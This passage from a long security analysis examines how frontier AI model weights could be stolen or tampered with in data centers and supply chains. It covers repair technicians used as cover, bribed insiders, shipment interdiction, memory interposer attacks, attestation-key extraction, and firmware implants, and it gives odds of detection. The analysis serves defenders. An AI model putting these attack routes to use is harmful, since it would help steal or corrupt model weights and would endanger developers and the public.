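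Shah and Feldman's scenario is therefore least likely for their own example, training the most advanced models. That takes a cluster that fills a building, and developers can keep it in the United States. Inference near users in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur fits the argument much better. It can run on far fewer machines, in a region where Chinese companies are also expanding, and perhaps through a smaller cloud provider that leases part of someone else's building. The developer might not know who the landlord is. Shah and Feldman advise companies handling frontier AI to at least find out who their neighbors are, which takes little effort and is hard to argue with.

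That advice is hard to follow when computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. A developer in that position finds it hard to reject a good data hall over concerns about a neighboring tenant.

### What a neighbor can reach

A neighbor who never opens another tenant's rack can't fit an interposer, even from a few inches away.

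Shah and Feldman don't explain what a device planted nearby would record. Electronics give off faint radio signals, and the power a rack draws rises and falls with its work, so a neighbor might learn when a cluster is busy. Reconstructing hundreds of billions of weights from such signals would be much harder. A tap on a network cable outside the rack would collect more, but a developer can keep that traffic encrypted in transit, since no one needs to compute on it along the way.

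Digital routes of attack look more practical. Flaws in virtualization software and GPUs have sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment. Those flaws matter when customers share machines, as they may in a cloud, and much less when each has its own servers and they share only the room. Management and cooling systems can also connect tenants who share nothing else, although an attacker who gets into the cooling system could more easily stop a model than copy it.

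An AI rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman write that the rule would still have allowed a Chinese tenant in the next rack, and they regard it as effectively dead.

The neighbor's advantage is a legitimate reason to be in the building regularly. He can learn when the guards change and which doors people prop open. He also meets the contractors, and Shah and Feldman note that short-term local workers constantly swap servers in these facilities. A contractor who repairs machines for both tenants can open the other company's rack on an ordinary work order, so a hostile tenant would do better to recruit him than to break in. To use an interposer, the two would still need control of the host software, which neither the lease nor the repair job provides.

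## Who opens the servers, and have any of them been caught tampering?

Most people who open a server in a data center do so because something in it has broken. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that probably happens 10 to 40 times a day, so a technician working on an open server doesn't stand out. As of December 2026, the public record of crime at data centers includes robberies, stolen equipment and a support worker who followed a fraudster's instructions, but no case involving an interposer.

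### Technicians, engineers, guards and cleaners

The operator or the cloud provider employs the technicians who do most of the routine work. They install racks, reconnect cables and swap failed parts. Oracle, for example, has been hiring such technicians at Abilene. The employer checks their backgrounds, plans their shifts and keeps the badge records. A developer that rents the servers learns only what its contract entitles it to know about the technicians.

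Manufacturers' field engineers come in for repairs that the resident technicians can't do. Cloud companies buy most of their AI servers from outside manufacturers and rely on those manufacturers to diagnose and maintain them, according to the trade site DZone. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping models running when hardware fails, reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month on its AI clusters and that many of the failures needed the vendor. A field engineer may work for a company that has no contract with the developer.

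Shah and Feldman warn about short-term contractors and also say that tampering is much easier overseas, where oversight is weaker. They give no figures, but both concerns are plausible. A temporary worker has less to lose than a permanent one, and the employer has had less time to get to know him.

Remote hands have a different weakness. They take instructions from a tenant who is usually elsewhere, so they have to judge whether a request is genuine before they touch the machine. Guards and cleaners have no reason to open a server, but a guard can let someone in or look away from a camera, and a cleaner can enter rooms where a stranger would stand out. Either would be more useful to an attacker as an accomplice than as the person who fits the device.

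Background checks can fail even at companies that handle government data. A Justice Department court filing (2026) describes a Washington company that served more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them on servers in Ashburn, Virginia. It hired two brothers, one in October 2023 and the other in March 2024, who had both pleaded guilty to federal computer crimes in 2015. The company employed them until February 2025, and prosecutors later charged them with computer crimes again. The case concerns login access rather than physical access, but repair subcontractors probably don't screen their temporary staff more carefully than this company screened its employees.

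### One repair, from fault to finish

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that diagnoses broken AI servers, describes Google's repair process in unusual detail. Google owns and runs its own fleet, so a site shared by several companies may well be less orderly.

When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine out of service. A set of stress tests then runs for many hours to check whether the machine is healthy. If it isn't, diagnostic software identifies which of more than 100 replaceable parts is at fault and gives a technician repair instructions. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first takes the processor out and puts it back. If that fails, the technician replaces the processor, and then the motherboard if the fault remains. The tests run again after each attempt.

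A stubborn fault can therefore bring several visits to the same machine. After a certain number of rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis from the software. In Google's trial, the software handled about 94 percent of cases on H100 servers and 83 percent on a new type of TPU server. In the remaining cases, a person decides what to take apart, and a long visit needs the least explanation.

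The customer sees very little of this. Google Cloud's *Report and repair faulty TPU hosts in All Capacity mode* describes how a customer can report a faulty machine, which Google then takes away for repair, typically for 3 to 14 days. The research firm SemiAnalysis says repairs typically take hours or days. Large providers keep spare machines ready to take over the customer's work, so the customer has little reason to ask about the broken one.

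In colocation, the tenant's rack has its own lock, and the operator's staff open it when the tenant files a request. Replacement parts may come from a cupboard on site or a contractor's warehouse. RDP, an Indian server vendor, advises customers to keep a spare pair of memory modules for each configuration. For large clusters, it suggests one spare GPU board or tray for every 32 to 64 GPUs, ideally held by the maintenance contractor. Spares held by the contractor could be altered before they are delivered.

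RDP also tells customers to record the serial numbers of their spares. Checking serial numbers can reveal a swapped memory module, but not an interposer installed beneath the original one. To find an interposer, someone would have to lift the module out and look at the slot.

The final test doesn't do that job either, because it checks whether the machine works. Battering RAM's board does nothing until it gets a command, so it might well pass. A device that slows the memory, as WireTap's equipment did, would be less likely to pass. Wen and colleagues describe servers in which faulty memory modules reduced bandwidth, causing errors elsewhere in the machine, and their software learned to trace these errors back to the memory. It would then send a technician to inspect the module, in the worst case the same one who fitted the device.

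A supervisor cannot fully rely on the repair log either. Wen and colleagues mention mis-recorded actions as a source of errors in Google's historical data. These were presumably honest mistakes, but a deliberately false entry could also get into the log.

Swapping a whole compute tray is now the standard field repair for the newest rack-sized AI machines, according to RDP. A tray weighs 30 to 60 kilograms and connects to the cooling system with quick-release fittings, so the technician can remove it without opening it. If the owner wants the tray repaired, someone still has to open it later, probably at a workbench and possibly in another company's building. The data center's cameras and badge readers would then no longer cover the most important part of the repair, when the tray is open.

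### Where the old parts go

A failed part under warranty usually goes back to the manufacturer. Older equipment goes to a disposal company, which wipes or shreds it and issues a certificate that the customer has to take on trust.

A driver for one such company pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiring to sell stolen goods, the trade publication Resource Recycling reported. Prosecutors didn't name the company, but the publication identified it as Wisetek from details in the court papers. The driver and a colleague collected retired equipment from government agencies and their contractors, and sometimes drove it straight to a reseller. One job they stole from included more than 400 laptops, 1,300 phones and 70 servers. The clients received certificates stating that the company had wiped their devices.

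A store owner in Virginia noticed government property tags on the devices, asked whether anyone would come looking for him, and paid $1,000 for the first batch. Two weeks later, investigators found 258 devices in his store that the company should have destroyed. At least one was connected to government cloud software.

This kind of thief couldn't use encrypted weights from a retired drive. A retired processor is a less obvious problem, because its buyer could extract the attestation key at home. Even if the developer's key server accepts only listed processors, it will accept the retired one until someone removes it from the list. A certificate of destruction is weak evidence that the chip was destroyed.

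### How often servers need opening

Companies seldom publish how often they open servers, so an estimate has to start from failure rates. Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model in 2024 is the usual reference. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 148 came from GPU failures and 72 from GPU memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Those 220 faults work out as

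220 / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9 percent per GPU per year,

or about 25 a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

Meta's newer paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, and GPU and GPU-memory faults caused just under a third of the total. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight in each of 12,500 servers, would have about 29 interruptions a day. Hardware would cause about 22 of them, including about nine from GPU or GPU-memory faults. That is a little over three GPU or GPU-memory faults per 100 GPUs per year.

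That is a large improvement on Llama 3, but repairs fell by less than interruptions did. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. If engineers remove a server before it stops a job, it doesn't cause an interruption, but someone may still have to open it.

Other recent figures are higher. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's new cluster in Ohio ran for about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions while training its latest models, and that later fixes raised this to more than 54,000. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs runs for 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, so it would have about 51 interruptions a day at the first rate and 44 at the second. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days, ten of them GPU faults.

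| Cluster | All interruptions per day, scaled to 100,000 GPUs | GPU and GPU-memory faults per day, scaled to 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 47 | 25 |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 29 | 9 |
| Meta, Prometheus, during training | 51 | Not given |
| Meta, Prometheus, after fixes | 44 | Not given |
| 504-GPU cluster (Lablup) | 61 | 36 |

The Lablup row is based on so few failures that one month with fewer failures would have changed it completely. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day, which is hard to reconcile with their figure for the smaller job. The 32,000-GPU job is the better guide to repairs because its data include a count for each type of part.

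For many of these faults, no one goes to the machine. All ten GPU faults in Lablup's cluster had error codes that call for a restart, a reset or no action. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures without replacing hardware, cites 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that removing the suspect machine and restarting the job resolved 73.1 percent of incidents in one job and 56.8 percent in another. The job recovers quickly in such cases, but the removed machine may still need a technician.

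As a rough check, if IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month refers to servers, a cluster with 12,500 of them would have 250 to 625 failures a month, or 8 to 21 a day. Repeat visits, new installations and precautionary part replacements would add to that, so 10 to 40 openings a day is a reasonable range. At that rate, technicians would open the average server between once every three or four years and slightly more than once a year.

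Some servers fail far more often than others, though. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators withdrew a machine from use. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. A few servers probably get opened repeatedly, while many others stay shut until someone upgrades or retires them.

Server memory modules, the part involved in an interposer attack, also rarely fail. Server memory, as opposed to GPU memory, caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 30 such interruptions a year. The true number of memory repairs must be higher, since modules often show errors before they stop a job. A technician who replaces a motherboard also has a reason to handle working modules, because he has to move them all to the new board.

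### Why a repair is good cover

To fit an interposer, someone has to shut the server down, open it and restart it, and a repair ticket gives them a reason to do all three. A restart in the middle of the night would normally raise questions, but people expect one after a reported fault.

The machine also stays out of service longer than the physical work takes. At Google, the tests take many hours and the wait for a technician is even longer. Meta keeps so many spares that more than 11 percent of the GPUs in its Ohio cluster have failed or are idle, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing The Register. With that many spares, nobody has to rush to fix a broken machine, and it can sit for days without anyone wondering why.

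Repair work gives an attacker a better opportunity to steal an attestation key than to steal weights. A server under repair isn't running a model, so it has no weights to take and no decryption key in its memory, but the processor still holds its attestation key. An attacker with TEE.fail equipment could extract that key, disconnect the equipment and send the server back with no added hardware inside. If the processor is on the developer's list of approved machines, the stolen key would pass that check too.

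Starting the server with his own software would also attract less attention, since technicians may have good reason to start a machine from a diagnostic system during a repair. A developer could close this gap by resetting a machine's attestation identity after every repair, as well as when it first goes into service.

Planting a device to use later is harder, because the only published board that an attacker could leave inside a closed server fits the older DDR4 memory.

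A technician usually can't choose which server breaks, but tampering with any of several servers might be enough, because a developer runs copies of the same model on many of them. An accomplice with software access could also direct the technician to a particular machine by marking it as faulty. Google Cloud lets ordinary customers do this with the TPU machines they rent. Information about faults can also reach many companies. Five share the monitoring of Lablup's cluster, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean branch.

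Cameras and staffing rules make it harder to hide tampering behind a repair. If two technicians always work together, both would have to be involved, and a three-hour visit for a ten-minute swap would look odd to anyone who compared the times. But at 40 repairs a day, a supervisor would have to compare the times for more than 14,000 visits a year to catch this.

### Robbers, fraudsters and bribed staff

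Robbers have taken servers from data centers by force. In October 2007, masked men cut through a wall at the hosting company C I Host's colocation site in Chicago, attacked the night manager and took at least 20 servers. The Register reported that it was at least the fourth break-in there in two years. That December, men dressed as police officers tied up staff at a Verizon data center in London and stole equipment.

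Thieves stole about 600 bitcoin-mining computers from data centers in Iceland in 2017 and 2018, possibly with inside help. Police arrested eleven suspects, including a security guard, according to the Associated Press. Organized crime has since turned to stealing AI hardware in transit, according to *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Robbing a data center is a bad way to steal a protected model. Unplugging a server erases the decrypted weights and the keys from its memory, and the drives hold only encrypted files. The developer also knows within minutes that the machine is gone and can then refuse to release keys to that processor.

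A theft in Ottawa comes much closer to what an interposer attacker would need. In October 2013, someone opened an online chat with support staff at the data center that housed the server of Canadian Bitcoins, a currency exchange. He claimed to be the exchange's owner and asked for help with the machine. According to the Ottawa Citizen, nobody asked him to prove his identity. The support worker restarted the server in a recovery mode that bypassed its security, and the fraudster took about 150 bitcoins, worth some $100,000 by the time the newspaper reported the theft in March 2014.

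The fraudster never entered the building. He used an honest worker's physical access to get control of the host software. Interposer attacks require both physical access and control of the host software. A TEE would have offered some protection, since a new host operating system can't read a protected virtual machine. But an attacker who had already installed an interposer could use the same trick to get the software access he lacked. Identity checks for remote-hands requests are cheap, and a tenant whose servers hold frontier model weights should insist on them.

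A US Customs supervisor allegedly removed processors, memory and drives from Homeland Security computers, replaced them with inferior parts and sold the originals online, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*. The estimated damage was $105,800. In Connecticut, a grand jury indicted a former systems administrator at the federal public defender's office who had physical access to the office's stock of devices, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut.

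Both cases involve offices, where people watch computers less closely than in a data center. The Customs case is still the closest known parallel to installing a memory interposer, because the accused man allegedly opened working government computers, removed the memory and put something else inside before closing them. However, he wanted to sell the parts, and selling them left evidence.

The price of bribing an insider is easier to study outside data centers. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data, then demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information. It expected the incident to cost between $180 million and $400 million. A later lawsuit alleged that an employee of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, received $200 for each photograph of a customer's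 account.

The bribes were tiny compared with the damage. But these workers could already see the data and only had to photograph a screen. A data center technician would have to bring in equipment, install it and perhaps come back for it, and the work ticket would show his name. He would presumably ask for far more than $200. Even a few million dollars would be a small expense for a buyer who wants a model worth billions, so the size of the bribe alone is unlikely to protect the weights.

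### What the missing case can show

Nearly all of these crimes were discovered because the criminals wanted money. The stolen government devices turned up in a store, the bitcoins disappeared from an account, and Coinbase received a ransom demand. A spy who copied a key and sold nothing would leave none of these clues. These cases therefore show that people with access to machines can be greedy or careless, but not how many have worked for an intelligence service.

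The lack of public reports does count against widespread planting of devices. In a cluster of 12,500 servers with 10 to 40 openings a day, a technician would have a roughly 25 to 70 percent chance of opening any given server within a year, if faults occur at random. If an attacker left interposers in 20 servers for that long, someone would almost certainly open at least one. The technician would still have to look under the memory, recognize the device and report it, and the employer would have to make it public. Any of these steps could fail, but dozens of planted devices would be hard to keep secret for long.

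One or two boards could easily go unnoticed, especially in servers that rarely break. An attacker who steals an attestation key during a repair and takes the equipment home leaves nothing to find.

The cheap attacks are also recent. Researchers published them in September and October 2025, so a criminal who learned of them then has had little more than a year to recruit someone and try. Prosecutions take longer than that. The disposal driver stole in 2023, and prosecutors announced the case in February 2025. If a technician tampered with a server in the spring of 2026 and his employer caught him, the case could still be secret.

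## Can servers and parts be altered before they arrive?

Half a dozen companies may handle a server before a data center technician first opens it. Leaked documents describe US National Security Agency (NSA) staff opening servers and routers on their way to buyers and putting implants inside. No public case involves a memory interposer or servers bound for a frontier developer.

### From the board factory to the rack

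A contract manufacturer, often in Taiwan, China or Mexico, solders the chips onto a server's main board. An integrator then adds the processors, memory, GPUs and network cards, loads the firmware and tests the machine. The integrator may be a brand such as Dell or Supermicro, or the contract manufacturer itself. The largest AI systems leave the factory as complete racks.

Truckers, airlines and freight companies carry the equipment from there, and it may wait in a warehouse if the data center isn't ready. When it arrives, the operator or the cloud provider signs for it and a crew installs it.

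| Stage | Who has custody | What someone there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and memory production | Chipmakers and memory makers | The design of a part |
| Board assembly | Contract manufacturer and its subcontractors | Parts on the board |
| Integration | Server maker | Firmware, memory modules, network cards |
| Freight | Truckers, airlines, freight companies | Whatever the time out of sight allows |
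| Warehouse | Logistics company or distributor | The same, with more time |
| Installation | Operator, cloud provider, contractors | Anything they have the tools and an excuse to open |

An attacker at the start of this chain can build the alteration into a part that looks like the others on the board, but may not know who will receive it. An attacker in the freight business can read the destination on the paperwork, but must open and reclose a finished machine without leaving marks. Made-to-order racks weaken this trade-off, because the integrator knows the customer from the start. Spare parts ship separately through the same chain, and technicians may install them years later during repairs.

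### How the NSA intercepted shipments

Interdiction means intercepting hardware on its way to the buyer in order to alter it. The best evidence for it is an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in May 2014. In it, an NSA manager explains that staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco box. One implant made contact only after several months, and the NSA then used it to explore the target's network.

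In December 2013, the German magazine Der Spiegel published a catalog of NSA tools whose pages dated from around 2008. One implant hid in the startup firmware of Dell servers, and someone without technical training could install it from a USB stick. Another was a small circuit that NSA staff attached to a Dell server's main board after taking the board out of its case. The catalog listed it at $500, including installation. An implant for HP servers came with a radio, so the NSA could communicate with a machine without using its network connection.

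These implants gave the NSA control of the server's software. They predate the TEEs in today's server chips, which should stop such an implant from reading a protected virtual machine. But people who can remove a main board can also remove a memory module and fit an interposer. Interdiction could therefore give one team both the physical access and the software control that an interposer attack needs, in a single session and without an accomplice in the data center. A firmware implant would also remain after the cloud provider installs its own operating system.

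Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that the company would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them. That makes it harder for an interceptor to pick out the right box. It would hardly work for a gigawatt campus that receives whole racks by the truckload.

### Trackers and counterfeits

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they suspected might go illegally to China. It cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the practice. Five others in the supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but in one 2024 shipment some were inside the Dell servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such program.

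If this account is right, someone put electronics into new AI servers without telling the manufacturer. The sources didn't know who did it or where on the route. A tracker doesn't need to touch the processor or the memory, so it is far easier to fit than an interposer. Resellers who suspected trackers found some of them, which suggests that a determined search works, but most server buyers have no such reason to search.

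Criminals have been getting altered equipment past buyers for years. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment from China and Hong Kong. According to the Justice Department, the counterfeiters disguised old or cheaper devices as new ones and sometimes added parts to get around Cisco's checks on software licenses and hardware. Some of the equipment ended up in US military systems, which is strong evidence that altered hardware can reach a buyer with a great deal to protect. Osborne (2026) says in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are also entering global distribution channels. Counterfeit products often fail, which is one way they get caught, but a spy would take more care than a counterfeiter trying to make a sale.

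### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put spy chips, some as small as a grain of rice, on Supermicro server boards at subcontractors' factories in China. The magazine cited 17 unnamed sources and wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested boards, including current models and versions from the period the story covered, and found no malicious hardware. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware researcher and one of the few experts Bloomberg named, later said he was uneasy because the story closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to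 the reporter.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published a second article, which described a longer investigation by US officials and covered altered firmware as well as added chips. Some of its sources were named, including Mukul Kumar, former security chief of the chipmaker Altera, who said officials had warned him in 2015 about spying hardware on Supermicro boards. His account came from a briefing rather than from examining a board. Supermicro called the article a collection of inaccurate allegations.

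Bloomberg has never produced an altered board, a photograph of one or a laboratory report. If the chips had gone to almost 30 companies, there should have been many altered boards, and security researchers had good reason to look for one. The lack of a specimen after eight years counts heavily against the original story. The claims about firmware are harder to dismiss, because altered firmware leaves no extra part to photograph.

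In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant that altered the firmware a Supermicro board's management chip read from storage. His demonstration showed that the kind of attack Bloomberg reported was technically feasible, but it provided no evidence that the attack had happened.

### What cargo thieves can reach

Thieves have stolen more than $100 million worth of AI data center equipment in transit since June 2026, according to a summary of an NBC investigation (Wilkins, 2026, *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*). NBC identified about two dozen such thefts across the United States since last year. Other reported totals are nearly $111 million (Brink, 2026, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*) and $150 million, which appears in the headline of another article (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves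 stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Some thieves take copper wire and construction materials (Hale, 2026, *Organized criminals are increasingly targeting data center cargo*), so a dollar total for data center cargo is a poor guide to the number of missing servers.

Thieves have targeted server shipments even when they had escorts. An unmarked police car was escorting a trailer of server equipment to a data center campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, when another driver rammed the police car. The trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. Thieves also rammed the escort of a $10 million server rack bound for Texas, and someone manipulated the GPS tracker. Gerardo Pachuca, a freight investigator, told NBC that the thieves had wanted that particular load.

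Those thieves evidently knew which vehicle to attack, so information about valuable shipments reaches people who shouldn't have it. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* lists hacked accounts and phishing among thieves' methods and reports a single theft of $38 million in Reno, Nevada. A shipper's employee could get the same information without hacking anyone. Other thieves know much less about what they are taking. Two trailers stolen from a warehouse in Fremont, California, in September, one of them with Nvidia's logo on it, contained about 40,000 pounds of sand.

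In the case closest to interdiction, a truck with a food transport company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware in Oakland on August 29, 2026, for delivery to Fort Worth. The hardware was worth a reported $11.4 million. Brink writes that the driver headed south and made several stops, each lasting multiple hours, and that investigators lost the truck in San Bernardino County. The victim, whom the police haven't named, reported the crime on September 13. The police confirm that they are investigating a grand theft, but they haven't confirmed the hardware's value or the carrier's identity. Investigators haven't explained the stops or established whether thieves impersonated a trucking company.

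Those hours would have been long enough to open a server, but the thieves kept the load, as thieves normally do. Someone who wants to tamper with a server has to deliver it on time and in its original packaging, or the buyer will investigate. No load in these cases arrived altered, but the cases do show that a trailer can disappear for days even if it sets out with a police escort. A spy who drove for a real freight company wouldn't need force to get access to the load.

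The freight company may also be separate from both the sender and the recipient. Fortune describes a shipment worth about $15 million that the contractor Ceva Logistics managed in Reno in July 2025. In such an arrangement, the buyer has to trust a company it may never have dealt with and any drivers that company hires.

Stolen equipment is sometimes recovered. Kundu reports in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* that police near Chicago found two trailers with an estimated $1.3 million of data center equipment in a truck yard. The owner of recovered equipment can't know who opened it while it was missing. If an insurer has already paid for the loss, it may own the equipment and resell it, perhaps as spare parts. A developer that wants to protect its model weights should keep recovered processors, memory and network cards out of its servers, because using them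 would save very little money compared with the value of the model.

### Parts made in China

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, treats tampering before installation as a neglected threat. An attacker could put a backdoor in cables, cooling equipment or power systems as well as in servers. The study considers parts from China especially risky, though it warns that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. It recommends that governments identify which parts come from China and move production to more trusted countries.

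In *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report, the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that Chinese factories make most or all of the supply of some critical data center components. It worried mainly about sabotage. One attack its sources described would cost about $20,000 and could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months or more. China could then delay the replacement parts.

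Both concerns are reasonable, but many of the parts in question can't access model weights because they aren't connected to a server's memory. Tampering with an electrical transformer or a pump can still stop a data center, and a altered power supply might reveal how hard a server is working.

Memory modules are an important exception. On a typical server module, a small register chip passes address signals from the processor to the memory chips. An altered register chip could in principle redirect addresses as the Battering RAM board does, with no extra board in the slot. The three main suppliers of these chips are Montage Technology of Shanghai, Renesas of Japan and Rambus of the United States. There is no public evidence that Montage has altered any of its chips. Memory makers also test the parts they buy, and altering a chip for one customer would endanger Montage's sales to the whole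 industry.

Moving production out of China would reduce the risk of tampering in Chinese factories, but not the risk of interdiction during shipping. The NSA didn't need to control the country where Cisco made its equipment, because it could intercept the equipment in transit.

### Altering a model from underneath

On October 29, 2026, the hardware security company Eclypsium published research with Nvidia on attacks that change a running model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

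A developer can verify a weight file before loading it. But once the weights are in memory, a sufficiently privileged component can change them, according to research quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026). The earlier check then no longer covers the weights the machine is using. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the components that could do this. The host's operating system and drivers are the easiest target.

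The consequences could be hard to spot. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that such hacking can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Geller gives the example of a change that makes a model more likely to write a particular kind of insecure code. Random damage is much more obvious. Osborne cites University of Toronto researchers who cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory.

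This is laboratory work on what an attacker can do after gaining privileged access. Altering a server in transit is one way to get that access, but the published accounts don't describe anyone doing so. A TEE should prevent much of the host's software and firmware from accessing the weights, so the results matter most for servers that run without one.

For theft, the small auxiliary computers inside a server are a bigger concern. One of these, the baseboard management controller, lets administrators manage a server remotely, even when the server is off. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of such controllers and wrote nine working exploits. Someone who compromises a controller can keep access to the server for a long time without being noticed.

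A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking and security tasks for the server it sits in. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov bypasses the startup checks on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, installs malicious code that loads before the DPU's operating system, and attacks the host server's memory from the DPU. Either device, if compromised, could give an attacker the control over host software that a technician working alone with an interposer lacks. An attacker could alter the firmware during shipping and leave the rest of the attack to an accomplice in the data center.

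### Would an altered memory module work?

New servers go through acceptance tests, which usually run them under heavy load for hours or days to find weak parts. As with the tests after a repair, a board that stays inactive could pass, but one that slows the memory probably wouldn't.

In the 2024 BadRAM attack, researchers rewrote the data on the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the processor. The module then reported more capacity than it had, so two addresses led to the same memory cells. An altered module looks normal and needs no extra board, which makes it well suited to tampering before delivery. AMD's current firmware checks for this alteration at startup. Battering RAM evades such checks, but an attacker would have to develop a DDR5 version of its board that fits in a closed server. A well-funded intelligence service could plausibly do that.

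In some AI servers, such as Nvidia's GB200 racks, the processor's memory is soldered to the board, so there is no module to swap and no slot to put anything in. Nvidia's newer Vera processors use removable modules again, but of a different type from the ones in the published attacks.

Reaching the right customer depends on where the attacker works. Suppose a developer gets one in ten of the servers that a factory makes, and someone in the factory alters 20 at random. The chance that at least one reaches the developer is

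1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent.

But about 18 altered servers would then go to other customers, any of whom might find the device. An attacker at the freight stage can choose a shipment by its address and alter only one server, which can be any that will hold the weights or their key.

The hardest part is controlling the altered memory module. It has no network connection of its own, so the attacker needs altered firmware, a radio or an accomplice to send commands and collect data. In a server with eight modules, a given piece of data would be in the altered one only about one time in eight, unless the host's software steered it there. The attacker may not need to collect much data, however. IAPS points out that model weights run to terabytes and are hard to carry off unnoticed, but a typical decryption key is only 32 bytes long.

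More simply, an attacker with a server in transit could start it with his own software, extract its attestation key and send it on, leaving no device behind. A technician could extract the key the same way during a repair. This takes power, equipment and preparation, so a truck driver couldn't do it on a lunch break, but a workshop like the one in the NSA newsletter could.

When the server arrived, the developer would add its processor to the list of approved machines. The attacker could then use the stolen key to impersonate that processor, but would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the developer's key server.

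### What buyers check on arrival

Buyers first check a shipment's seals, its weight, and the route its tracker recorded. These checks catch careless tampering, but they can miss more careful work. The NSA repacked boxes it had opened so that they looked untouched, and thieves have manipulated trackers.

Some manufacturers also supply a signed list of the parts they installed. Dell, for example, sells a service that lets customers compare a server with its factory record when it arrives. This protects well against parts being swapped after the factory made the record. Like any check of serial numbers, it would miss an interposer beneath an original module.

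Another check compares the server's firmware with known good copies. Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises a database of 15 million firmware images for this purpose. The company's research on attacks helps sell its product, but the method addresses the sort of implant that the NSA's catalog describes. The check can't find a device that doesn't alter the firmware.

To find an interposer, someone has to open the server and look under the memory modules, or X-ray it. Apple inspects the servers for its own AI cloud with high-resolution images, but most buyers open a sample at best. If one server in a delivery of 12,500 has been altered, opening 125 gives a 1 percent chance of finding it. If 20 have been altered, the chance of finding at least one is still only about 18 percent. Opening all of them would take 6,250 hours at half an hour each, or roughly three years for one person.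 The buyer of a cluster worth billions of dollars can afford that, but the inspectors would be one more group of people with physical access to every server.

It may be cheaper to install the memory only after the server reaches the data center. A buyer could order the modules separately and have two people install them and photograph every slot. The modules could still be altered, but an attacker on the truck could no longer hide a board under them.

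Inspection can't reveal whether someone has copied a machine's attestation key, so the owner also needs to reset the machine's attestation identity when it goes into service. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to ask Oracle to do that.

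## What can the US, Britain, Australia and EU states order an operator to do?

Compelled access is access to machines that an operator gives because a government orders it to. The five kinds of power that governments use to compel access differ in what they permit at the machine and in whether they apply to a company that controls only the building and holds no data, which is roughly Crusoe's position at Abilene.

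### Five kinds of power

An order to hand over data requires a company to produce files or records that it holds. Such an order works well against a cloud provider. A company that controls only the building can produce badge records and camera footage, but it has no model weights to hand over.

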